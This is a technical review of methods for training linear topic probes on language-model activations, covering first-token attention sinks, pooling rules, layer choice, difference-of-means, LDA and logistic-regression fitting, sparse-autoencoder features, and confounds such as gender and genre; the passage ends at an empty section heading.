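The first token's activation is very large in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured its norm in six models, including Llama-3-8B, on 7,500 maths problems. The norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the jump to a few layers near the start of the network and finds that others near the end cancel it. The large values persist in the layers between, where topic probes often take their activations,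 because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

These values appear to let an attention head change little when none of the available tokens is useful. Each head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, has to distribute a total weight of 1 over those tokens. Many heads put most of this weight on the start token, which passes on almost nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward output that made the activation large in Llama-3-8B, the sink disappeared.

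Keeping the start token in the average adds a fixed vector divided by the passage length:

h = a₁ / n + (a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

Suppose a₁ has 1,000 times the norm of an ordinary activation. Its contribution to the average then has 3.3 times the ordinary norm in a 300-token passage and 2.0 times in a 500-token passage. The other tokens together can contribute at most about one times the ordinary norm. A probe can therefore estimate a passage's length from the average's component along a₁.

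This matters if passage length correlates with the label. Suppose every medical passage has 420 tokens and every other passage has 400. The difference of means then contains the term a₁ × (1/420 − 1/400), whose norm is about 0.12 times that of an ordinary activation. The probe will give shorter passages lower scores for reasons unrelated to medicine. If the two groups have the same mix of lengths, this term is zero. Even then, the start token can add noise to the scores unless the probe direction is perpendicular to a₁.

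The length effect has been derived, but its influence on topic probes does not seem to have been measured directly. The closest evidence comes from *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which used probes to separate plausible from specious claims about research methods. The specious claims were shorter, and length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81. The researchers used linear regression to find a direction for length in the activations of OLMo 3.1 32B and removed it. The probe still reached an average AUROC of 0.79 on subject areas it was not trained on, so length was a confound but did not account for all of the signal. The researchers did not test whether the information about length came from the first token.

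A simple remedy is to leave the start token's activation out of the average but keep the token in the model's input. Removing it from the input can make the model's predictions worse. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), the prediction error of a model trained with a fixed start token rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when the token was removed. Models trained without a start token formed a somewhat weaker sink at whatever token came first. In those models, the first activation depends on the opening word, but perhaps only slightly, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the properties of the token with the huge activation stay highly consistent across inputs.

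The problem varies between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that the huge values disappeared from Gemma-2-9B when the start token was missing, but only shrank in Gemma 3 models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared an ordinary Qwen model with one whose attention has gates that can turn down its output. The largest activation value was 17,536 in the ordinary model, at the first token, and 378 in the gated one. Punctuation marks and other special tokens can have huge activations too, so every token's norm is worth checking before averaging.

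### Comparing the pooling rules

In *PoolBench*, Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), with everything else held fixed. The 37,693 passages come from 20 public datasets. Nearly all are 300 to 500 tokens long, but those for toxicity and politeness are shorter. For each model, Agarwal used the layer at which mean pooling did best, which slightly favours mean pooling. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over the concepts and models.

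| Rule | What it does | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical mean | Averages each quarter of the passage, then averages the four results | 0.780 |
| Attention-weighted mean | Gives more weight to tokens that receive more of the model's attention | 0.770 |
| Mean | Averages all tokens | 0.770 |
| Normalised mean | Divides each activation by its norm, then averages | 0.769 |
| Content words | Averages only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.768 |
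| Random token | Keeps one token chosen at random | 0.765 |
| Last token | Keeps the final token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | Keeps the largest value in each position | 0.748 |
| Frequency-weighted mean | Gives common words less weight and removes the main direction of variation | 0.606 |
| First token | Keeps the first token | 0.502 |

The first token's score is what one would expect if its activation is the same in every passage. However, Agarwal also lists a rule called CLS, which has the same definition but scored 0.663. At least one of the two rules must have worked differently from its description.

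The hierarchical mean's lead is also hard to explain. If a passage has 400 tokens, each quarter has 100, and averaging the four averages gives exactly the plain mean. If it has 401, the quarters have 101, 101, 101 and 98 tokens, and each token's weight differs from its weight in the plain mean by at most about 2%. Agarwal suggests that the rule gives less weight to tokens at the extremes, but it gives slightly more weight to the last ones. The lead seems more likely to come from a difference in the code that the description doesn't mention.

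The large size of the start token's activation seems to have done little harm to the plain mean on *PoolBench*, though the evidence is indirect. By Agarwal's formula, the plain mean includes this token. The normalised mean shrinks it to the size of the others, and the score changed by less than 0.001. This may not hold on other datasets, because the positives and negatives in *PoolBench* have similar lengths, so the probe had little to gain from detecting length.

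Small differences in the overall scores can hide larger ones on individual concepts. Six concepts, including academic tone and computer-code documentation, were so easy that nearly every rule did well, and five were so hard that none did, so a better rule could gain little on either group. For the six concepts in between, Agarwal reports that the hierarchical mean beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. But in her detailed results for conditional statements in Llama-3.1-8B, the last token scored higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.49 for the hierarchical mean.

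A ranking based mostly on style and syntax may not hold for topic. The frequency-weighted mean, for example, discounts common words such as "the", "however" and "might". These words help to distinguish an academic abstract from a restaurant review, so discounting them discards useful evidence about style, but it could help a topic probe. *PoolBench* also wasn't designed to vary how much of a passage carries the concept, so it can't show how well the rules work when long stretches of unrelated text dilute the concept.

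Tests on other properties suggest that whether the mean or the last token works better depends on where in a text the evidence lies. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two in three models. For the sentiment of Yelp reviews, the mean's AUROC was higher by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the truth of short answers, the mean's AUROC was lower by 0.007 to 0.016, and two of the three differences were significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging suits sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that the last token generally worked better than the mean at deeper layers for telling rhetorical questions from real ones. A single sentence can make a question rhetorical,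 and the model may represent this only at the end.

Topic is usually spread over a passage, which favours the mean, but the few direct comparisons have mixed results. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, sorted patents into 14 technical fields, such as chemistry and electrical engineering. The last token achieved an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.866, the mean 0.851 and the maximum 0.840. On a private collection with five classes, the mean scored 0.864 and the last token 0.853. However, they also trained small additions to the language model, which could learn to gather the relevant information at the last token. A frozen model can't do this, so these results probably overstate how well the last token would compare with the mean in a frozen model. In Hazenoot and colleagues' study of single sentences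 from company reports, the last token was best for environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content.

Averaging also works for text that the model writes itself. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that the mean activation over generated tokens summarised the content better than any single token's activation. Averaging suits generated text better than a passage the model only reads, because generated tokens come after the whole prompt and can all draw on it. In a read passage, early activations have little context, but the mean gives them as much weight as later ones.

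### Learning the weights

Attention pooling learns from the labelled examples how much weight each token should get. It adds a query vector q to the probe. The product q · aᵢ says how relevant token i is, and a softmax turns these products into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(q · aᵢ) / [exp(q · a₁) + … + exp(q · aₙ)]

s = α₁(w · a₁) + α₂(w · a₂) + … + αₙ(w · aₙ) + b

Training adjusts q and w together while the model stays frozen, so the probe has about twice as many parameters to learn as with mean pooling. If q is zero, all the weights are 1/n and the rule reduces to mean pooling. One can still display each token's contribution, αᵢ(w · aᵢ), but it now depends on the other tokens through the softmax, and the probe's output is no longer a linear function of the activations.

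In the dilution example, suppose q · aᵢ is 4 for on-topic tokens and 0 for the others. Each on-topic token counts e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much as an off-topic one, so the 20 on-topic tokens receive 74% of the total weight. The expected score rises from 0.1 to about 1.5, above the threshold of 1. But if the passage has 4,000 tokens and still only 20 about medicine, those 20 receive 22% of the weight and the score falls to 0.43, below the threshold.

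*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports problems of this kind with probes that look for harmful content in long inputs to Google's Gemini models. Probes with softmax weights raised too many false alarms on long texts. The researchers replaced the softmax with a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned queries, which also stops harmless text from diluting a short harmful part. They also tried computing an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeping the highest.

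The research group EleutherAI compared attention pooling with simpler rules on two small Gemma models. On a group of datasets that included AG News (news articles sorted by subject), the mean generally beat the last token, and attention pooling with eight queries beat the mean on most datasets. Results with a single query were mixed. On a second group of datasets, the last token generally beat the mean, and attention pooling with eight queries was not clearly better than the last token. Attention pooling with eight queries always beat the mean when both used the same optimiser, but not always when the mean used the optimiser that suited it best.

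Learned weights can also perform very poorly. In one classification task in *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), attention pooling on Llama-3-8B scored 51 on average with a standard deviation of 34 across runs, compared with 89 for a simpler weighted average. On GPT-2, attention pooling scored higher, 87 to 74. The low average and large variation on Llama-3-8B suggest that some runs failed to learn a useful rule. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* guards against unlucky runs by training three attention probes from different random starting points and averaging their scores.

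Attention weights are harder to learn when the topic is rare. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested attention pooling for detecting unsafe answers, using features computed from the activations. With unbalanced classes, it consistently did worse than a matched linear probe with mean pooling. The paper attributes this to the probe having to learn which tokens to weight as well as how to score them, when a few positive examples provide little signal for choosing the tokens. With 700 medical passages that are about medicine throughout, a simple average dilutes the topic signal very little and doesn't require learning any token weights.

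## Choosing the layer and fitting the classifier

After choosing mean pooling, a researcher still has to choose which layer to take activations from and how to fit the classifier's weights to 1,400 labelled passage vectors. Many researchers use a middle layer, which is usually a safe choice, though there is little evidence that the middle is best for topic. The fitting method needs more care, because 1,400 passages are too few to determine 4,096 weights.

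### Reasons for a middle layer

Activations in the first few layers carry little context, so they barely distinguish the word "discharge" in a text about hospital patients from the same word in a text about batteries. In the last few layers, the model is close to predicting the next token, and its activations may hold less information about the passage as a whole. A middle layer should avoid both problems.

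For *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a programming task before it had written any code. The AUROC peaked at layer 30 and declined slightly towards layer 36. The paper suggests that this decline occurs because later layers focus more on predicting the next token.

This argument is weaker for averaged activations than for single ones. Even if the late activations represented only the likely next word, those words would often be "patient", "dose" or "symptoms" in a medical passage, so an average over 400 tokens would still reveal the topic, just as an average of word vectors does.

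Early layers have the advantage of preserving which words occurred. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of 25 models to recover a word's dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked"). Linear classifiers were 80% to 100% accurate in the first layers and became less accurate with depth. The drop was steepest in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from about 90% to 30%. A topic probe on a deeper layer therefore has more context but somewhat less access to individual words, and these two effects may partly cancel out.

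Much of the evidence for middle layers comes from tasks other than topic detection. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested three models on MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings (single vectors that represent whole texts). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. But many MTEB tasks compare vectors directly, for example by the angle between them, so irrelevant directions affect the result. A trained probe can give those directions little weight, so using the final layer may hurt it less. The comparison also favours intermediate layers because it compares the best of many with a single final layer.

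### Measured layer curves

Probes for topic, or for similar properties, are often most accurate late in the network. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports topic probes on diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in or correcting many positions at once. Accuracy peaked at 95.3% at layer 23 of 28 in Dream and at 95.7% at layer 28 of 32 in LLaDA, while accuracy for sentiment levelled off at earlier layers. The paper attributes this to topic depending on many tokens and so needing deeper processing. These models use context on both sides of each token, so their accuracy curves across layers may differ from those of models that read from left to right.

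Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for genre in Mistral-7B, a left-to-right model. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, they trained probes on averaged activations from each layer, and performance rose with depth. The best F1 score was 0.98 on five categories of generated text, such as narrative and code, and 0.71 on eight categories of web page, such as news reports and personal blogs.

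The rise with depth can be very small. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) fed activations from different layers of a small model, ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, into a topic model of the 20 Newsgroups posts. One of its measures was purity, or how well the resulting groups of posts match the newsgroups they came from. It was 0.501 with a middle layer, 0.512 with a layer at three-quarters depth and 0.520 with the final layer.

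Other results favour early layers. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared layers across 25 models and 13 datasets, including AG News. With mean pooling, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs. They suggest that averaging exposes evidence carried by individual tokens, which fits the finding that early layers preserve word identity. However, the models had at most 581 million parameters, and the left-to-right ones were tested only on multiple-choice tasks, so the result is weak evidence about which layer to probe for topic in a model like Llama-3-8B.

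Agarwal tried three layers in each *PoolBench* model. Among them, mean pooling did best at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2-9B, and in the middle of Mistral-7B.

The exact choice of layer matters little when nearby layers perform about equally well, as they do in several studies. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths in each of three models on truth, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question. In every model, a layer 44% of the way through, which they had chosen in advance, had an average AUROC within 0.004 of the best layer's. The researchers who studied code correctness repeated the choice of layer on 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was chosen on 16 splits, layer 29 on 13, and various other layers on the rest.

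*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compared middle-layer and last-layer probes that predict whether a model needs an outside tool for a task. The middle layer had the higher AUROC in four of six models and the last layer in the other two, with gaps of 0.004 to 0.028. Joining the activations of all layers into one vector raised AUROC above the better single layer in every model, by 0.024 to 0.033. For Llama-3.1-8B, the joined vector has 135,168 numbers instead of 4,096, which makes overfitting more likely and the probe direction harder to interpret.

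The best layer may also differ by topic. Bouwens looked for such differences between categories of task in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (2026), training 128 probes on four models' activations from 215 prompts in 16 categories. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others. Accuracy fell in the late layers of Mistral-7B, whereas Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues found that genre became easier to read with depth in a model also called Mistral-7B.

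Bouwens says the data can't support a precise ranking of the 16 categories by how early each becomes readable. Two models can be compared by correlating their rankings, but with only 16 categories, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation was about 0.65 or more. It would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about half the time, so failing to find agreement between two models would not show that they differ. There were also only about 13 prompts per category, and the ranking depended heavily on preprocessing. Rankings from standardised activations had a correlation of 0.287 with rankings from raw activations, and 0.101 with rankings from activations scaled to equal length. Bouwens therefore reports only broad early, middle and late phases.

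Choosing a middle layer is thus better described as a habit that rarely does much harm than as a finding about topic. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, calls the choice of layer in probing studies "often ad hoc". A fixed rule can still be useful when trying every layer is impractical. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) recommends using activations from about 60% of the way through a language model, taken after a normalisation step inside the layer rather than from the residual stream. This improved results in most of its evaluations and recovered much of the gain from an exhaustive search.

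A researcher can test a topic probe at every layer, because one run of the model produces all the layers' activations and fitting 33 small classifiers takes little extra time. The researcher can compare the classifiers on validation passages, since choosing the best one on the test passages would inflate its score. If several layers score within the margin of error, any of them will do.

A probe fitted at one layer may not work at another. Henry computed the difference of means at each layer for 17 concepts in 29 models, and compared its direction at the start and end of the stretch of layers where each concept became most separable. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error explains little of this change, because repeated estimates at a single layer had a cosine of about 0.97. The direction can therefore change a lot across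 layers even when probes fitted at each layer are about equally accurate.

### Three fitting methods

Let μ₁ be the average of the 700 medical passage vectors and μ₀ the average of the 700 others. The difference of means uses

w = μ₁ − μ₀

b = −w · (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

With this bias, the probe marks a passage as medical exactly when its vector is closer to μ₁ than to μ₀. The method has nothing to tune, but it doesn't account for how passages vary around the two averages.

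Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this variation into account:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here S is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each of the 4,096 numbers varies among passages with the same label and how each pair varies together. The bias has the same formula as before. This w maximises the variance of the scores between the classes relative to their variance within each class (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes the effect as giving less weight to directions in which activations vary strongly for reasons unrelated to the label. If each class has a normal distribution and both share the covariance S, no other score has a higher AUROC.

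Regularised logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the two groups. It chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a medical passage and 0 for any other, and pᵢ is the probe's probability that passage i is medical. The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

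The penalty links logistic regression to the difference of means. At the minimum, the weights satisfy

2λw = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

where hᵢ is the vector of passage i. If λ is very large, the weights are tiny and every pᵢ is close to 0.5. Each medical vector then counts +0.5 and each other vector −0.5, so the right-hand side is 350(μ₁ − μ₀), which points along the difference of means. If λ is very small, most passages have pᵢ close to yᵢ and drop out of the sum, so the few passages nearest the boundary determine the direction. Tuning λ therefore decides whether the probe relies on the averages of the two groups or on their hardest cases.

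### Why almost any labelling can be separated

Three points in a plane that don't lie on one line can be split by a straight line however one labels them. Four points at the corners of a square can't if each pair of opposite corners shares a label. More dimensions allow more points. To separate 1,400 passages perfectly, it is enough to find w and b such that

w · hᵢ + b = tᵢ

for every passage, where tᵢ is +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. These are 1,400 equations with 4,097 unknowns. Unless some passages are duplicates or exact combinations of others, the equations have a solution for every possible list of labels, so training accuracy of 100% is guaranteed in advance. With random labels, it takes about 8,194 passages (twice 4,097) before the chance of a perfect split falls to one half.

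The equations also leave 2,697 unknowns free, so infinitely many probes sort the training passages perfectly, but these probes can give very different scores to new passages. Regularisation narrows the choice by penalising large weights, which stops the probe from relying on tiny differences that happen to separate these 1,400 passages.

Without a penalty, logistic regression has no best solution here. Once w and b separate the passages, doubling both makes every prediction more confident and reduces the loss, so the weights keep growing until the software stops.

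The right penalty strength depends on the scale of the activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that C, the inverse of the penalty strength, worked best at 0.001 for probes on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* uses C = 1, after rescaling each column to a standard deviation of 1. These values aren't comparable, and a value copied from another model can be badly wrong. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Larger activations need smaller weights to produce the same score, so the same penalty has far less effect on them.

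LDA has its own difficulty with few passages. The matrix S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 1,400 passages can't determine them. In at least 2,698 of the 4,096 dimensions of the space, the estimated variation is exactly zero, so S has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ trusts the estimated covariance, while a very large one makes S irrelevant and gives the difference of means again. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of the average variance per dimension, so that the same setting means roughly the same thing in every model.

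### How correlations help and mislead

An example with two numbers per passage, x and z, shows what LDA gains from S. Suppose x rises with medical content and with formal style, while z rises only with formal style. Medical passages are as formal as the others on average, so the class means differ by (1, 0). Within each class, x and z each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because both rise with formal style.

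The difference of means gives weights (1, 0) and ignores z, since z has the same average in both classes. LDA gives weights proportional to (1, −0.8). It subtracts 0.8z from x, which removes most of the variation in x that comes from style.

A formal business letter might have x = 1.6 and z = 2, and a casual message about an illness might have x = 0.2 and z = −1. The difference of means scores the letter at 1.6 and the message at 0.2, which is the wrong order. LDA orders them correctly, scoring the letter at 1.6 − 1.6 = 0 and the message at 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

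If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ( w · (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(2v) )

where v is the variance of the score within a class and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. Both probes have w · (μ₁ − μ₀) = 1. The difference of means has v = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. For LDA, v is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the AUROC is 0.88.

Now suppose the researcher applies both probes to a new collection in which the class means are the same but the correlation is −0.8. Subtracting 0.8z now adds variation instead of removing it:

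| Correlation in the new passages | Difference of means | LDA weights from the old passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| −0.8 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

LDA does better than the difference of means only while the correlation stays above 0.4. Logistic regression with plenty of data and a weak penalty would learn the same weights as LDA in this example, so it runs the same risk. The difference of means keeps its score here only because x has the same means and variance as before, so other changes in the data could lower it. Finding out whether real correlations change this much requires testing on passages from new sources.

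Rescaling each column to a standard deviation of 1 before taking the difference of means doesn't provide the same benefit, because it adjusts for columns that vary a lot but not for columns that vary together. In this example it would change almost nothing.

### Comparisons on real activations

Two benchmarks have compared the simple methods on many concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts in *AXBENCH*, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of features inside the models, so they range from specific subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to patterns in computer code. Language models wrote 144 training texts for each concept, half of them positive. The test set included hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. The table lists the average AUROCs alongside Agarwal's from *PoolBench*,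 where most concepts concern style or syntax.

| Method | AxBench | PoolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.737 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.731 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 | – |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | 0.652 | 0.706 |
| Representation engineering (RepE) | 0.712 | 0.591 |

PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the direction along which the activations vary most. RepE in AxBench does the same for differences between randomly paired activations, scaled to equal length. Neither method in AxBench uses the labels to find its direction, and the largest variation in a set of texts may be unrelated to the concept. PCA may do better in *PoolBench* because Agarwal applies it to differences between positive and negative passages.

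In AxBench, difference of means and logistic regression did not differ significantly overall, but the better method varied by layer. On Gemma-2-9B, difference of means scored higher at layer 20 (0.955 to 0.933), and logistic regression scored higher at layer 31 (0.942 to 0.921). Wu and colleagues trained the logistic probe on single tokens, each labeled with the label of its whole text, so their probe differs slightly from the passage probe described here.

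The word-count result matters for topic detection because a classifier with no access to the language model came within 0.028 of the best probe, despite the hard negatives. Wu and colleagues note that this baseline exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. The gap was wider when positives were rare. They added 3,600 negatives, so that about 1% of the texts were positive, and chose the threshold that maximised each method's F1 score. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for the difference of means, from 0.908 to 0.675 for logistic regression, and from 0.881 to 0.529 for word counts.

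The difference of means' 0.006 lead in *PoolBench* is harder to interpret. The averages cover all 19 pooling rules, including the poor ones. Logistic regression matched or beat the difference of means on easy concepts and fell behind on hard ones, which Agarwal attributes to overfitting. But on several hard concepts, the average AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.41. She calls this near chance, yet with 700 passages per class, it is too far below 0.5 to be ordinary sampling error.

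The way she built these concepts may be one cause. She made each negative by changing a few words in a positive passage. The scores come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the passages and tests on the rest. If a passage was in the test part while its near-copy was in the training part, the probe would have been trained on almost the same vector with the opposite label, and would tend to give the wrong answer. In that case, the scores on the hard concepts measure how strongly each method memorises its training passages, and are poor evidence of how well it detects a concept.

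Sadeghi and Becker provide evidence for taking covariance into account. They varied λ in the regularised LDA formula and tested each direction on held-out texts. For both truth and sentiment, in all three models, the best directions for detecting the property were closer to LDA than the best directions for changing the model's output, which tended towards the difference of means. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* cites a related argument that some apparent advantages of non-linear probes come from poorly estimated covariance, and that regularised LDA closes much of the gap.

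With 1,400 passages, it makes sense to fit both the difference of means and logistic regressions with several penalty strengths, then compare them on validation passages. If they do equally well, the difference of means has the advantage that it can't exploit correlations that may not hold elsewhere.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A probe can use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of raw activations. The SAE splits the activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. If one feature responded to medicine, a probe for medicine might need only that feature and far fewer training passages.

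In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task they selected the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. Every method used the last token at layer 20, where the ordinary classifiers performed best.

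They tested whether adding the SAE probes to the other options and picking the best on validation data would improve results. The SAE probes won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. The SAE probes also gave no average advantage with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced classes, and they did not beat plain logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

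SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on altered test data. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the concept.

AxBench also found that SAE features detected concepts less well than the difference of means. The feature whose description matched the concept had an average AUROC of 0.695, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to inaccurate feature descriptions. Using the training labels to help choose the feature raised the average to 0.917, which was still below the difference of means.

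Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. A probe on the highest value of each SAE feature across the text outperformed probes on raw activations. Their SAE was large, with about 512,000 features, and they kept the 1,000 most useful ones for each task.

Pooling may explain part of the disagreement. Taking the maximum of an SAE feature preserves a brief mention that the last token might not reflect, while taking the maximum of each raw dimension tends to work badly. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat last-token probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes used the maximum. That figure dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use attention pooling. Tillman and Mossing's raw probes used the last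 token or the maximum, so some of the SAE's advantage could have come from a weak baseline. They also found that averaging activation vectors after scaling them to equal length worked much worse than using the last token, although the same method did slightly better than the last token in *PoolBench*.

The 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that pooling may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differ in their models, features, classifiers and baselines.

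*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression on these activations detected the features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder (SAE) reached about 0.88. Because the activations did contain clean features, the SAE's lower score means it recovered them imperfectly.

SAEs may capture topic better if they are trained on longer stretches of text. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens and used their features to sort scientific papers into eight fields. The best version assigned 82.9% of papers from later years to the right field. It also did better than the other versions with only 1 to 256 labeled examples per field.

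Even when SAE features don't improve accuracy, they can help researchers interpret a probe, because many have written descriptions. If a medicine probe relies on a feature described as "names of hospitals", the researcher can check whether the probe is detecting hospital names rather than medicine more broadly. But the descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description referred to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

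## What the probe responds to besides topic

Fitting a probe finds weights that separate the positive passages from the negative ones, but the two sets may differ in more than topic. In the medicine example, the 700 medical passages may differ from the 700 others in vocabulary, genre, source, format or length, and in style if a language model wrote some of them. A probe that responds to one of these differences can still score well on held-out passages, because those passages have the same differences.

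### A profession probe that detected gender

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) includes an extreme case. Marks and colleagues trained a linear probe on averaged activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. The texts were professional biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset labelled with each person's profession and gender. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

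| Training set | Correct on profession | Agrees with gender | Correct on profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors and female nurses | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Balanced | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The figures in the first row reveal what the probe did when gender and profession conflicted. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For people in the conflicting groups, an answer that is wrong about profession agrees with gender, so

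(a + b) / 2 = 0.619

(a + 1 − b) / 2 = 0.874

which gives a = 0.993 and b = 0.245. The probe was almost perfect on the kinds of people it was trained on, and it sorted about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses by gender. A researcher who tested it only on more male professors and female nurses would have seen an accuracy of about 99% and no sign of a problem.

Averaging may have made gender the easier signal. A biography repeats "she" or "her", and every occurrence shifts the average in the same direction. A follow-up post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, supports this explanation. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and again trained on male professors and female nurses. A probe at layer 1 then reached 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group. With a different model, a probe on averaged layer-0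 vectors reached 92.7%, so separating the two professions required almost no context. At layer 4, which the original probe used, a probe reached only 86.5% after the same deletions, perhaps because deeper activations still carried gender inferred from first names.

Marks and colleagues used a different remedy that didn't require knowing the confound in advance. They identified 67 sparse-autoencoder features that influenced the probe's answers, inspected each one, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a faster way of selecting features and reported similar accuracies in three language models.

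### How a partial imbalance affects the probe

Most collections are less lopsided than this, but a partial imbalance can also mislead a probe. Suppose 80% of the medical passages are journal articles and 20% are forum posts, while the other passages have the opposite mix. Suppose also that, apart from noise, each passage vector is a sum of a topic part and a genre part:

h = t u + g v

Here t is 1 for a medical passage and 0 for any other, g is 1 for a journal article and 0 for a forum post, and u and v are fixed vectors at right angles. The difference of means is then

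w = u + (0.8 − 0.2) v = u + 0.6 v

Suppose a probe for medical text has the direction w = u + 0.6v, where u is the shift in activations from medical content and v is the orthogonal shift from journal style. The probe picks up v because journal articles are more common in the medical class of its training data. A medical forum post then scores ‖u‖², and a journal article about something else scores 0.6‖v‖², so the probe ranks the article above the post if v is more than about 1.3 times as long as u. If both classes had the same mix of genres, w would not include v.

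Linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression can correct for much of this, because each class contains both genres and they can use the variation within each class. When genre and label coincide completely, as gender and profession did in the biographies, no fitting method can separate them using the labels alone.

The imbalance is easy to detect once each passage has a genre label. In this collection, a score that depends only on genre has an AUROC of 0.80. But if the researcher compares medical journal articles only with non-medical journal articles, and does the same for forum posts, that score has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe whose AUROC falls sharply when computed within each genre was relying on genre. This check works for any property that the researcher can label, provided both classes contain some passages of each kind.

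### Genre

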